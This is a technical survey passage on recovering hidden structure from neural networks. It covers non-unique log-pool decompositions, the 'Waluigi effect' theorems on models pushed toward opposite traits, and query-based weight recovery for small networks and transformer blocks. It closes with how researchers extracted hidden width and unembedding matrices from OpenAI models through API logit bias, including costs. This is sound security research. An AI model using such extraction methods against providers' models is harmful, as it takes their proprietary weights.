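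Combining known distributions is straightforward, but recovering them from the combined distribution is difficult. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) starts from a background model and several models that each represent one concept. At every token, it multiplies the background probability by the ratio of each concept model's probability to the background's, then normalises. With two concept models, the product before normalisation is p₁p₂/p_b, where p_b is the background probability. The exponents 1, 1 and −1 sum to one, as in a log pool, but Lee and colleagues' definition does not allow a negative exponent.

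### Many splits of one distribution

Take a model that gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With equal weights, this is the log pool of

(0.667, 0.2, 0.133) and (0.333, 0.4, 0.267).

For the first token, 0.667 × 0.333 is about 0.222, whose square root is 0.471. The other two tokens give 0.283 and 0.189, and dividing all three by their sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the same distribution is also the log pool of

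(0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5) and (0.588, 0.353, 0.059).

These are quite different accounts of the model. In the first pair, both contributors weight the second and third tokens in the ratio 3 to 2 and differ only on the first token. In the second pair, both weight the first and second tokens in the same ratio and differ on the third. A tester cannot determine from the output which difference is "really" inside the model.

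Any distribution Q that gives no token zero probability can be one contributor in such a pair. Dividing the square of each model probability by Q's probability for the same token, then normalising, gives the other. The second contributor offsets Q's departures from the model's distribution, so the two pool to that distribution. In the first pair, Q was (0.333, 0.4, 0.267). Dividing the squares 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 by these numbers gives 0.75, 0.225 and 0.15, which normalise to (0.667, 0.2, 0.133).

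Lee and colleagues prove two general versions of this. Their Theorem 11 shows that any distribution without zeros is a log pool of any number of contributors (two or more), with any weights, as long as at least two weights are positive. The contributors can all differ from one another and from the pool. They prove this by choosing all but one of the contributors almost freely and using the last to cancel the rest. Theorem 12 shows that one can extend any list of contributors specified in advance, by adding at least two more, so that the whole list pools to the desired distribution. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so both theorems apply to the full output of any ordinary language model.

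Lee and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, since a theory of agents should allow an agent to have any number of goals. But it is a serious problem for recovering contributors from behaviour, because Theorem 12 means that no output could rule out a proposed contributor. For example, a distribution that strongly prefers the word "banana" could contribute to every model's answer to every question.

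A distribution over 50,000 tokens has 49,999 free numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Two contributors together have 99,998. Requiring them to pool to the observed distribution imposes 49,999 conditions, so 49,999 numbers remain undetermined even if the weights are already chosen. Each further contributor adds another 49,999 undetermined numbers.

Observing a model on more prompts does not make its contributors unique. The theorems concern a single prediction, but the same construction can be applied separately to every possible prompt. Let P be the model and Q any other language model with the same vocabulary. Squaring P's probabilities, dividing by Q's and normalising defines a third model, and P is the log pool of Q and this third model on every prompt. In this sense, a model trained on poetry is a contributor to a model trained on legal contracts. In Konda's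 theorem about attention, the function of a generic network determines its effective parameters. Here, even the complete input-output function leaves the contributors almost entirely undetermined, and the alternatives are different distributions, not the same ones in another order.

### Requiring every contributor to gain

A further condition might rule out the artificial splits. Lee and colleagues propose one, motivated by the idea that a stable coalition should benefit its members. Let each contributor score a token by the logarithm of the probability that the contributor itself gives it. Its welfare gap is its average score when the pool chooses the tokens, minus its average score when it chooses them itself:

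Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

where both sums run over all tokens. A positive gap means that the pool produces tokens the contributor considers likely, and does so more reliably than the contributor would alone. Lee and colleagues call a group strictly unanimous if every member's gap is positive.

The gap also equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the contributor and is never negative. A contributor can therefore gain only if its entropy is higher than the pool's. "Welfare" in this sense doesn't depend on whether the pool's predictions are correct. In one proof, Lee and colleagues pool a distribution with a sharpened copy of itself, which gives more probability to the tokens that were already most likely. The original gains unless it is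 uniform, because the pool produces those tokens more often than the original does.

With only two tokens, the contributors cannot all gain. Let xᵢ be the probability that contributor i gives the first token, and x the pool's probability. The gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

The pool of two different contributors always lies between them. If they give the first token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.786. The moderate contributor gains 0.075 because the pool picks its preferred token more often than it would itself. The other contributor loses 0.25. If the two prefer different tokens, both lose. At least one contributor loses whatever the weights are, and this remains true with more than two contributors.

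With three or more tokens, every contributor can gain. Lee and colleagues construct contributors that share a favourite token but have different second choices. Suppose two contributors are choosing a greeting, and both give "Hello" a probability of 0.899. One gives "Howdy" 0.1 and "Greetings" 0.001, and the other reverses these two numbers. Because each gives the other's second choice such a low probability, "Howdy" and "Greetings" both fall to 0.011 in the equal-weight pool, and "Hello" rises to 0.978. Each contributor is much less likely to get its second choice but more likely to get its favourite, and each gains about 0.13 overall. The construction works for any number of contributors and any weights, as long as no contributor has all the weight and the probabilities of the second choices are small enough.

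Some combinations still fail to benefit every contributor. Lee and colleagues show that if each contributor puts nearly all its probability on a different token, no set of weights all above some minimum lets every contributor gain. Contributors also can't gain from a pool that is uniform over the vocabulary, because no contributor's distribution is more uncertain than the uniform one.

Under linear pooling, unanimous gains are impossible for any number of tokens. The average of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average. The entropy terms in the formula for the gap therefore have a negative weighted average, and the divergence can only lower it, so at least one contributor must lose. The first split of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) illustrates this, because the plain average of its two contributors is also (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and they lose 0.228 and 0.003. The contributors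 in the second split lose 0.198 and 0.298, so the new requirement would exclude both splits.

### The splits that remain

Requiring every contributor to gain does not make the split unique. Lee and colleagues do not state this as a theorem, but it follows from their lemmas. Suppose every contributor gains in some split, and two of them have equal weights. We can multiply each token's probability in one by a factor close to 1, which may differ between tokens, and divide that token's probability in the other by the same factor. After normalising, the two changes cancel in the product, so the pool stays the same. If the weights are unequal, raising the factors to suitable powers makes the changes cancel. Each contributor's welfare gap is a continuous function of its distribution, so the gap stays positive if the factors are close enough to 1. Infinitely many choices of factors meet this condition,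 so infinitely many splits produce the same pool while every contributor gains.

The changes can be large, as the greeting example shows. The table gives three ways to split the same pool, (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), into equally weighted contributors.

| First contributor | Second contributor | Gain of each |
|---|---|---|
| (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) | (0.899, 0.001, 0.100) | 0.129 |
| (0.945, 0.053, 0.002) | (0.945, 0.002, 0.053) | 0.067 |
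| (0.976, 0.018, 0.007) | (0.976, 0.007, 0.018) | 0.007 |

A tester who saw only the pool could not say whether its contributors have a strong liking for different greetings or are nearly identical.

The last row is also an exception to the claim in Lee and colleagues' abstract that small changes around a fixed pool cannot make every contributor gain. They wanted to rule out the trivial strategy of copying a distribution several times and altering the copies slightly. Their proof shows that the weighted average of the gains is zero to first order, so if some contributors gain, others must lose. But the theorem excludes the case where each alteration is uncorrelated with the pool's log probabilities. All the first-order gains are then zero, and higher-order terms determine who gains. Shifting probability between two equally likely greetings is such an alteration, and for a pool this concentrated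 the higher-order terms are positive.

The requirement also doesn't determine how many contributors there are. Replacing a contributor with two copies that split its weight leaves the pool and every gap unchanged, and the copies can then be altered in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues prove that both copies still gain if the alterations are small enough. Large alterations can make a copy lose even though the original contributor gained. Whether a group counts as unanimous can therefore depend on how finely we choose to divide it.

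One could narrow the choice by adding a rule, such as preferring the split in which the worst-off contributor gains most. But every candidate split reproduces the model's behaviour equally well, so the choice would depend only on the rule. One would need a reason to think that training favours such splits before treating the chosen one as a fact about the model. Training rewards the model for predicting text, and it isn't clear why that should increase the worst-off contributor's gain.

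### The Waluigi theorems

Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model towards a desirable trait reportedly makes it easier to push the model into the opposite one. The effect is named after Waluigi, a villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. In the theorem, Luigi is a contributor with a desirable tendency, and another contributor opposes Luigi if its log probabilities correlate negatively with Luigi's under the pool.

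If Luigi's weight increases while the pooled distribution changes only slightly, other weight changes must offset the effect on the logits. Lee and colleagues' inequality implies that either a contributor opposing Luigi gains weight or one that agrees with Luigi loses it. They emphasise the first possibility, in which Waluigi grows stronger. Since the weights sum to one, Luigi and Waluigi can both gain weight only if a third contributor loses it, and that loss must not itself provide the offset. The conclusion also depends on keeping the output nearly fixed, because training that can substantially change the model's behaviour can increase Luigi's weight without any compensation.

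In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues show that when the model can change only by a limited amount, bringing out a Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a set of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. Reweighting the existing contributors changes the logits only in certain directions, and a new contributor adds a direction. If the new direction affects the bad outcomes in a way the existing ones don't capture, the best available change improves. The same algebra applies whether or not the new direction represents a villain. The result is first-order, so it is valid for very small changes, and it leaves out the risk and other downsides of bringing out the bad behaviour.

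Both theorems take a particular list of contributors as given, so non-uniqueness affects them both. Anyone can use the cancelling changes described above to create opposed contributors, by tilting one copy of a distribution towards a trait and another copy away from it. Finding a Waluigi in a split is therefore no evidence that the model contains one. Lee and colleagues suggest viewing the contributors as personas that emerged during training, but their theorems do not show that the contributors in any particular split correspond to personas or circuits in a real model.

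### Measurements on trained models

An investigator with open access to a transformer can examine what each part that writes to the residual stream adds to the logits, so they don't have to invent contributors that pool to the right output. They still have to decide how to group the parts and which convention to use for turning their contributions into distributions, but this is a smaller problem.

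In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor applied the welfare gap to such architectural parts in trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They asked whether the gap measures anything about trained networks and left aside whether the parts are agents. They measured it for individual components, for components divided randomly into groups, and for groups that a search algorithm had selected. They called a division feasible if its worst-off group had a gap of zero or more, which is slightly weaker than requiring every group to gain.

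A feasible division means little unless we know how often one occurs by chance. Ren and colleagues therefore estimated this rate under three null comparisons: random divisions drawn uniformly, matched for size, or matched on the residual stream. These nulls are meant to represent groupings with no special significance. Matching for size, for instance, guards against a division passing only because its groups are large or small.

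Random divisions of Llama were often feasible, those of Pythia rarely were, and those of Gemma never were under any of the three nulls. Feasibility is therefore weak evidence that a particular grouping of Llama is the right one, though a feasible division of Gemma would be more remarkable.

Ren and colleagues then looked for feasible divisions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful candidates, then combines and alters them. The algorithm found a feasible division in every combination of model and setting they tried except one. This alone is weak evidence of structure, because there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways to divide just 64 parts into two groups, and a good search may find one that satisfies almost any criterion.

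The scrambled-weight controls address this worry. Ren and colleagues scrambled each model's parameters while matching the standard deviation within each weight tensor, or array of weights. This kept the architecture and the typical size of the weights but removed what the model had learned in training. In every combination, feasibility collapsed for both the random divisions and the search. The architecture, the scale of the weights and the power of the search are therefore not enough to explain the earlier successes. Feasible divisions depend on something that training produced.

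It is still uncertain what that something is. Ren and colleagues list subagent structure, distributional coherence and a broader coherence of the decomposition as possibilities. The last two deserve serious consideration because, by the mathematics of the gap, a contributor can gain only from a pool that is less uncertain than the contributor itself. Trained models often make confident predictions, so if scrambling also flattened their outputs, feasible divisions would become harder to find whether or not the original parts behaved like agents. A more demanding control would use scrambled networks whose outputs are as concentrated as those of the trained models.

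The measurements were stable when Ren and colleagues recomputed them on held-out data. Whether they carried over to a different body of text depended on the model and on whether they concerned single components, random divisions or selected divisions. This makes it harder to treat the groups as lasting parts of a model, since a persona or tendency should be recognisable in more than one kind of text.

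## Recovering hidden weights by querying small networks

The theorems in the last two sections concern an investigator who has the exact output for every possible input. Researchers have also tested how well weights can be recovered from a finite number of queries. They hide a network's weights from a recovery algorithm, let the algorithm query the network, and compare the weights it returns with the true ones. Because behaviour determines weights only up to symmetry, they first match each recovered neuron or attention head to its closest true counterpart and adjust for differences in scale and sign. The components are again weights and weight matrices, and the networks have at most about a million parameters.

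### Finding where the slope changes

Each crease in a ReLU network's output reveals a neuron. Suppose the hidden network is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1),

and the investigator knows only that it has two ReLU neurons. Holding x₂ at 0, they find that the output at x₁ = 0 is −1, with a slope of −2, and that the output at x₁ = 10 is −3, with a slope of 1. The lines −1 − 2x₁ and x₁ − 13 cross at x₁ = 4, where both equal −9. A query there does return −9, so there is almost certainly a single bend between the two points. Had there been several, the answer would normally have been different, and the investigator would have searched each half separately.

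Next they measure the slope in both input directions on either side of the crease, and find that it changes from (−2, 1) to (1, 7). The difference, (3, 6), is the first neuron's incoming weights (1, 2) multiplied by its outgoing weight 3. Since the crease passes through (4, 0), it must be the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, which gives the bias. Because of the rescaling symmetry, they can't determine how the product splits between incoming and outgoing weights.

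The investigator still has to find out which side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 the neuron is active on, because 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) and 3 ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 4) produce the same change in slope across it. The two candidates differ by 3(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), which is linear and so has no crease. After finding all the creases, the investigator can therefore choose the active sides that leave no unexplained linear term.

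In a deep network, the search finds creases from every layer, and the straight ones reveal the first layer, as in the proof by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues. The investigator can then calculate that layer's output for any query and repeat the search on the remaining layers. However, they can give the next layer only inputs that the first layer can produce.

Eric Baum published algorithms for learning neural networks from examples and queries in 1991. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) begins its history of model extraction in 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that online prediction services revealed enough information to copy several kinds of model. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used slope changes to recover the weights of deep ReLU networks. So did Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov,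 who treated the task as a problem in cryptanalysis and recovered the weights to high precision. By 2024 researchers had found polynomial-time algorithms for broad classes of ReLU networks.

### Comparing oversized imitators

These methods don't work on networks with smooth activation functions, which have no creases. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) instead trains new networks, called students, to imitate the outputs of the hidden network, called the teacher.

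Training one student network of the teacher's size and reading off its weights often fails, because the student gets stuck at a poor imitation of the teacher. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 four-neuron students on a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, and none learned to match it. Larger students train more easily, but they contain neurons that the teacher doesn't have.

Suppose the teacher contains the neuron 2σ(3x + 1), where σ is the activation function. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly might contain 0.5σ(3x + 1) and 1.5σ(3x + 1), which add up to the teacher's neuron. It might also contain 4σ(7x − 2) and −4σ(7x − 2), which cancel. Martinelli and colleagues show that every perfect student contains the teacher's incoming weights, though for some activation functions they may differ by a sign or a scaling factor. The cancelling pairs are arbitrary, so they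 differ from one student to the next.

Expand-and-Cluster uses this difference. It trains several oversized students, groups all their neurons by incoming weights, and keeps the groups that recur across students. It then merges each group into one neuron. For a deep teacher, it recovers the first hidden layer this way, uses that layer's outputs as inputs for a new set of shallower students, and repeats the process until it reaches the last hidden layer. A final round of training adjusts all the recovered weights together.

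Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 synthetic teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. They made the teachers difficult to recover by including many neurons whose boundaries run parallel. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 of the 150. Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of neurons and the other seven had at most four too many. Most failures were on teachers with many neurons per input dimension, where even large students trained slowly.

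They also recovered networks trained to classify small images, with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons. The abstract reports an overhead of less than 10 per cent in layer size, but the overhead was that low for only 10 of the 15 networks in the main comparison. It was between 11 and 28 per cent for four others, and 92 per cent for a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 images. The recovered version of a deeper network, which had three hidden layers of 30 neurons, had four extra neurons, all in the last hidden layer.

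The algorithm needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its chosen class, but ordinary images were enough as inputs. For one teacher trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing worked about as well. The main difficulty is training the students, which must imitate the teacher almost perfectly before their neurons line up with the teacher's. Martinelli and colleagues say that the computation this takes has so far limited them to small networks.

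### Attention from queries of one and two tokens

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (January 2026) that a single attention head is easy to recover. The investigator knows the architecture and can submit sequences of any length, made of any vectors. The head returns one exact number, computed at the last token. The unknowns are a score matrix W, which combines the query and key matrices, and a value vector v.

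With one token, attention gives that token all the weight, so the output is the token's product with v. With two tokens, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, which can be inverted. If tokens are single numbers, two queries are enough to recover both v and W. For example, let v = 2 and W = 1.0986. The sequence (1) returns 2, which is v. The sequence (2, 1) returns 3.5. Its tokens have values 4 and 2, so attention gave the first token a weight of 0.75. The scores of these two tokens differ by W, so W is the inverse sigmoid of 0.75, which is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or 1.0986.

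Each two-token query gives one linear equation for W. With vectors of width d, the investigator needs d queries for v and d² for W, or 590,592 in total when d is 768. The recovery is exact if v is not zero. An attention head's score matrix usually has a rank much lower than d. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a number of queries proportional to the rank times d is then enough, with high probability. In the models they cite, heads have dimension 128 and the width is 4,096 or 8,192, so the saving could be large.

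An error in the output matters more when the attention weight is near 0 or 1. If attention gives a token a weight of 0.999 and the investigator measures 0.9991, the inverse sigmoid changes by about 0.1. The same error at a weight of 0.5 changes it by only 0.0004. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale the inputs so that the attention weights stay between about 0.38 and 0.62. If the norm of W has a known bound and the nonzero entries of v are not too small, the error they can tolerate in each output shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. This is far milder than the loss of sensitivity that Konda found in stacks of attention layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that, under stronger assumptions, knowing only whether each output is positive is enough to estimate W and v.

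The method extends to a head followed by a ReLU layer without biases. Each attention score is a product of two tokens, so reversing the sign of every token leaves the scores unchanged. It does reverse the sign of the vector that attention passes to the ReLU layer. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, subtracting the output for the reversed tokens from the original output removes the ReLU and leaves the output of a plain attention head. The investigator can recover W from such differences, and can recover the feed-forward weights from one-token queries if an algorithm for that kind of ReLU network is available.

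Attention layers with several heads in parallel are harder to recover. If two heads have the same score matrix, they always attend to the same tokens, and the output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. Value vectors of 1 and 3 would give the same output as 2 and 2. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that multi-head attention is not identifiable in general. But their counterexample requires heads with identical score matrices, which random weights would almost never produce, so it doesn't rule out recovering typical multi-head layers.

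### Smooth feed-forward layers and their curvature

Many transformers use GELU or SiLU activation functions, which resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off. In August 2026 Hasan and Vassilev showed how to recover part of such a layer from its curvature. A neuron with incoming weights w curves the output only in the direction of w, so its contribution to the matrix of second derivatives is a multiple of the rank-one matrix wwᵀ. The multiple depends on the input and the output coordinate, but wwᵀ stays the same.

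One measurement of curvature is not enough to separate the neurons. With two inputs and two neurons, suppose the second-derivative matrix for one output coordinate is the identity,

[1 0; 0 1].

This is the sum of the rank-one matrices for directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of those for (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If another output coordinate gives

[3 0; 0 1],

only the first pair works, because every mixture of the second pair has equal numbers on the diagonal. An investigator can thus recover the neurons' directions by looking for a single set of rank-one matrices that explains several measurements at once.

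Hasan and Vassilev tried this on vision transformers they had trained on CIFAR-10. Each feed-forward layer had 64 inputs, 128 neurons and 64 outputs. They assumed the investigator knows the architecture and activation function, and can send any vector directly to the layer and read its whole output. To estimate the curvature, they queried points around a central input and compared the outputs, which takes 8,193 queries for 64 inputs. Each query returns all 64 output coordinates, so the investigator can form many different mixtures from the same queries, up to the limit set by the outputs. Hasan and Vassilev used 16 mixtures.

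Across three trained models of each kind, the average absolute cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. The cosine was at least 0.90 for about 87 per cent of the GELU directions and 91 per cent of the SiLU directions. The method clearly recovered structure, but only approximately, since a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. The curvature measurements also do not determine the sign or length of each neuron's incoming weight vector, the biases, or the outgoing weights.

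With only four mixtures, the average cosine was about 0.53 and no direction reached 0.90, but the directions the algorithm found still reproduced the measured curvature well. Four mixtures are too few to determine all the unknowns in a layer of this size, which requires at least five. An investigator without the true weights could easily have mistaken this fit for a successful recovery.

Hasan and Vassilev then held the recovered directions fixed and fitted the remaining weights to 12,000 further input-output pairs. With the new layer in place of the original, the classifier gave the same answer as before on 93 per cent of images for GELU and 95 per cent for SiLU. This agreement is weaker evidence about the directions than the cosines, because a layer can learn to imitate another without sharing its directions, and the rest of the classifier was unchanged.

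When the layer's outputs were rounded to four decimals, the average cosine for one GELU network fell to 0.33, but it returned to 0.92 when the queried points were 0.3 apart. The curvature estimate divides differences between outputs by the square of the distance between the points, so rounding errors affect it less when the points are further apart. At a distance of 0.01, rounding can change a diagonal entry of an output coordinate's second-derivative matrix by up to 2, compared with only about 0.002 at a distance of 0.3. The larger distance makes the estimate less local, but the layer was smooth enough for this to matter little.

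### A complete transformer block

An investigator with a whole transformer block can't query its attention or feed-forward layer separately. Normalisation rescales the vectors before each layer, residual connections mix the two layers' outputs, and the feed-forward layer receives a vector that depends on the unknown attention weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered both layers from the output of the whole block. They report that earlier work in 2026 had recovered multi-head attention and gated feed-forward layers only in isolation or in simpler combinations.

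The investigator in this experiment knows the architecture, all the layer sizes and the small constants used in normalisation. They may submit any sequence of vectors up to a given length and size, and see only the output vector at the last token. The block has no positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents the order of the tokens.

Zheng and colleagues start with queries that make the attention scores irrelevant. If the last token is the zero vector, all its scores are zero, so every head gives every token the same weight. Attention then returns the average of the normalised tokens, multiplied by the sum of the heads' value maps. The investigator can make this vector longer or shorter by changing how many copies of a token the sequence contains. The residual connection passes the change directly to the output, but normalisation keeps the input to the feed-forward layer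 almost constant. In the version with a ReLU feed-forward layer, the part of the output that grows steadily therefore reveals the sum of the value maps. This stage took 6,144 queries for the largest block of this kind.

The investigator can use one-token queries to recover the feed-forward layer. There is only one token to attend to, so attention returns that token multiplied by the sum the investigator already knows. The investigator can therefore calculate the layer's input and, by subtracting the residual connection, its output. Zheng and colleagues collected 163,840 of these input-output pairs for the largest ReLU block.

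Zheng and colleagues couldn't search for creases in the classical way because its tiny steps disappear in low-precision arithmetic. Instead they trained a network with twice as many neurons as the hidden layer to fit the pairs, much as in Expand-and-Cluster. They needed only one network because they could use the creases to tell which of its neurons were real. If the fit is exact, the fitted neurons on a true crease add up to the hidden neuron's change in slope, while those on any other crease cancel out. They merged neurons with nearly the same boundary, kept the strongest groups and used the remaining linear term to work out on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. They also tested blocks with SwiGLU, a gated layer used in many current language models, in which each neuron multiplies a smooth function of its input by a second linear function. They applied a version of the curvature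 method to the fitted network for these blocks.

Once the feed-forward layer is known, the investigator can work backwards from the block's output to attention's output. Several attention outputs may fit the same block output, so Zheng and colleagues also query the sequence with every token negated. As in Bhattamishra and colleagues' method, this flips the sign of attention's output without changing its scores, which gives a second set of equations for the same unknown.

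Attention's output is a sum over heads, so the investigator still has to separate them. When the tokens vary, each head contributes a rank-one matrix to the change in the output. The strength of the contribution depends on the tokens, but the matrix's two factors do not, so the investigator can separate the heads by finding the factors that many measurements share. The method fails if two heads' strengths always vary together, as in the counterexample with identical scores. Once the heads are separated, two-token queries recover the rest of each head's weights. For the largest ReLU block, recovering the heads took 185,648 queries. A final 12,800 queries were used to refine the attention weights and then all the weights together.

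Zheng and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times on blocks with between 2,128 and 1,049,088 parameters, and every run succeeded. They repeated each test in four number formats, each time running the hidden block in that format too. The table gives the errors for the largest ReLU block, which has 788,224 parameters and eight heads.

| Number format | Approximate decimal digits | Error in block output | Error in worst head | Error in worst neuron |
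|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 16 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| FP32 | 7 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 | 3 | 0.08% | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| BF16 | 2 | 0.66% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

The errors closely follow the precision of the format, so the procedure itself loses little of the information in the outputs. Even with two digits, it recovered the worst neuron to within about 3 per cent.

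The largest block, which has a SwiGLU layer, took 268,088 queries in most formats, or 0.26 per parameter. Each query returns a vector of 256 numbers, so the investigator received about 65 numbers for every parameter.

All these blocks had random weights. Random heads and neurons tend to be distinct and active, which helps a method that has to tell them apart. Trained blocks may contain heads that are nearly identical or neurons that rarely activate. Recovery would also be harder if training tends to produce weights with more hidden symmetries, as Grigsby and colleagues conjecture. Zheng and colleagues leave blocks from trained language models to future work.

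### How far this is from a deployed model

The most important difference is that a user can send only tokens, not arbitrary vectors. A vocabulary doesn't normally include a token whose embedding is zero, or pairs of tokens with exactly opposite embeddings, so most of the queries to the complete block would be impossible. The limitation is less serious for a single attention head, because ordinary pairs of tokens would still give linear equations for the score matrix if the investigator knew the embeddings. But the embeddings of a closed model are hidden weights too, and positional encodings would complicate the equations.

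Depth is another obstacle, because a deployed model has dozens of blocks and a user never sees the output of the first one. The investigator would have to recover each block through all the blocks after it, and any error in one block would affect the calculated inputs to the next. Zheng and colleagues describe a concurrent method by Xiaoen Lin and colleagues for recovering several layers. It separates the layers by scaling the input vectors, which a text interface doesn't allow, and it needs the final vectors at every position. Lin and colleagues tested it on small synthetic models using 128-bit arithmetic, about twice the precision of FP64.

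Rounding alone looks like a smaller problem. The experiments with FP16, BF16 and four-decimal outputs show that a single layer or block can be recovered from rounded values if the investigator can choose the inputs freely. They don't show that rounding would be equally harmless after dozens of layers, where a weight's effect on the output may be much smaller.

Weights are harder to recover when an interface returns only partial outputs, such as a few probabilities or a sampled token. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits of information. Seven billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, so an investigator who saw only sampled text would need at least seven billion tokens to determine them all exactly, unless the weights were compressible. An interface that returns logits provides far more information per query, and researchers have used logits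 to recover the last layer of a deployed language model.

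## What the outputs of deployed language models reveal

Someone who can only send text to a language model may still be able to recover its unembedding, the weight matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that commercial interfaces returned enough information to work out a model's hidden width, and one group also recovered the matrix itself.

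### Why the last matrix is exposed

Take a model with five tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden width of 2. Let its unembedding matrix W have the rows

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 1).

Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. If three prompts lead to the final vectors (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, 4), the logits are

(5, 0, 5, 5, 10), (3, 4, 7, −1, 10) and (−3, 4, 1, −7, −2).

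An investigator who sees only these three lists can notice that the third equals the second minus 1.2 times the first. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because the final vector has only two coordinates. The number of linearly independent lists therefore equals the hidden width.

A model such as LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its first 4,096 responses can all be independent, but later ones are combinations of earlier ones. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. Rounding makes these combinations inexact, so researchers calculate singular values, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction. When the values are ordered from largest to smallest, they drop sharply after the position equal to the model's width.

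The responses also contain the matrix. Placing the first two lists side by side gives a matrix with the rows

(5, 3), (0, 4), (5, 7), (5, −1), (10, 10),

which is W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix of final vectors. The investigator now has W up to an invertible change of coordinates. In the new coordinates the three final vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1.2, 1), and they produce the same logits as before.

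### What researchers recovered in 2024

Commercial interfaces don't return complete lists of logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined these features to compare other tokens with the most likely one, the reference token. Suppose a bias of 20 raises a rare token's probability to 0.90, while the reference token's falls to 0.09. The first probability is ten times the second, so the rare token's biased logit is higher by log 10, or 2.3. Its logit without the bias is therefore 17.7 below the reference token's. Each query can compare four tokens with the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the width,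 the investigator can use a subset of tokens slightly larger than the width.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the calculation on six open models, using their full logits. For five of them, the result was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but gave a result of 757. When they examined 10,000 of this model's final vectors at its default precision, the vectors varied in only 757 directions. At higher precision all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the others. The method had measured how many dimensions the model noticeably used. Konda's numerical test on attention missed weights with very small effects for a similar reason.

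With OpenAI's permission, they then applied the method to five of the company's models.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding width | Cost of recovering matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

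OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues recovered the unembedding matrices of ada and babbage with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 per entry, after choosing the change of coordinates that best matched the true matrix. On the open models, a random matrix had an error of about 0.02. The choice of coordinates can't explain such a close match, because the matrix has far more entries than the change of coordinates has free numbers. This is because a vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. For LLaMA 7B, the matrix has 131 million entries and the change of coordinates would have 17 million free numbers. The unembedding is still only about 2 per cent of that model's weights.

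For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the estimate too high. The argument is plausible but not strong, as babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. They inferred from this width that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, which also assumes that the model had a typical width for its size.

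Outputs can also reveal how a model normalises its final vector and whether the model has been updated. LayerNorm, one of the two common normalisation methods, first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each one, which removes one dimension. A learned bias added afterwards usually hides this. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the bias by subtracting the average response from every response, and the missing dimension showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Finlayson and colleagues used the space of possible logits to detect updates. If a model's answers change but this space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

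### How providers responded

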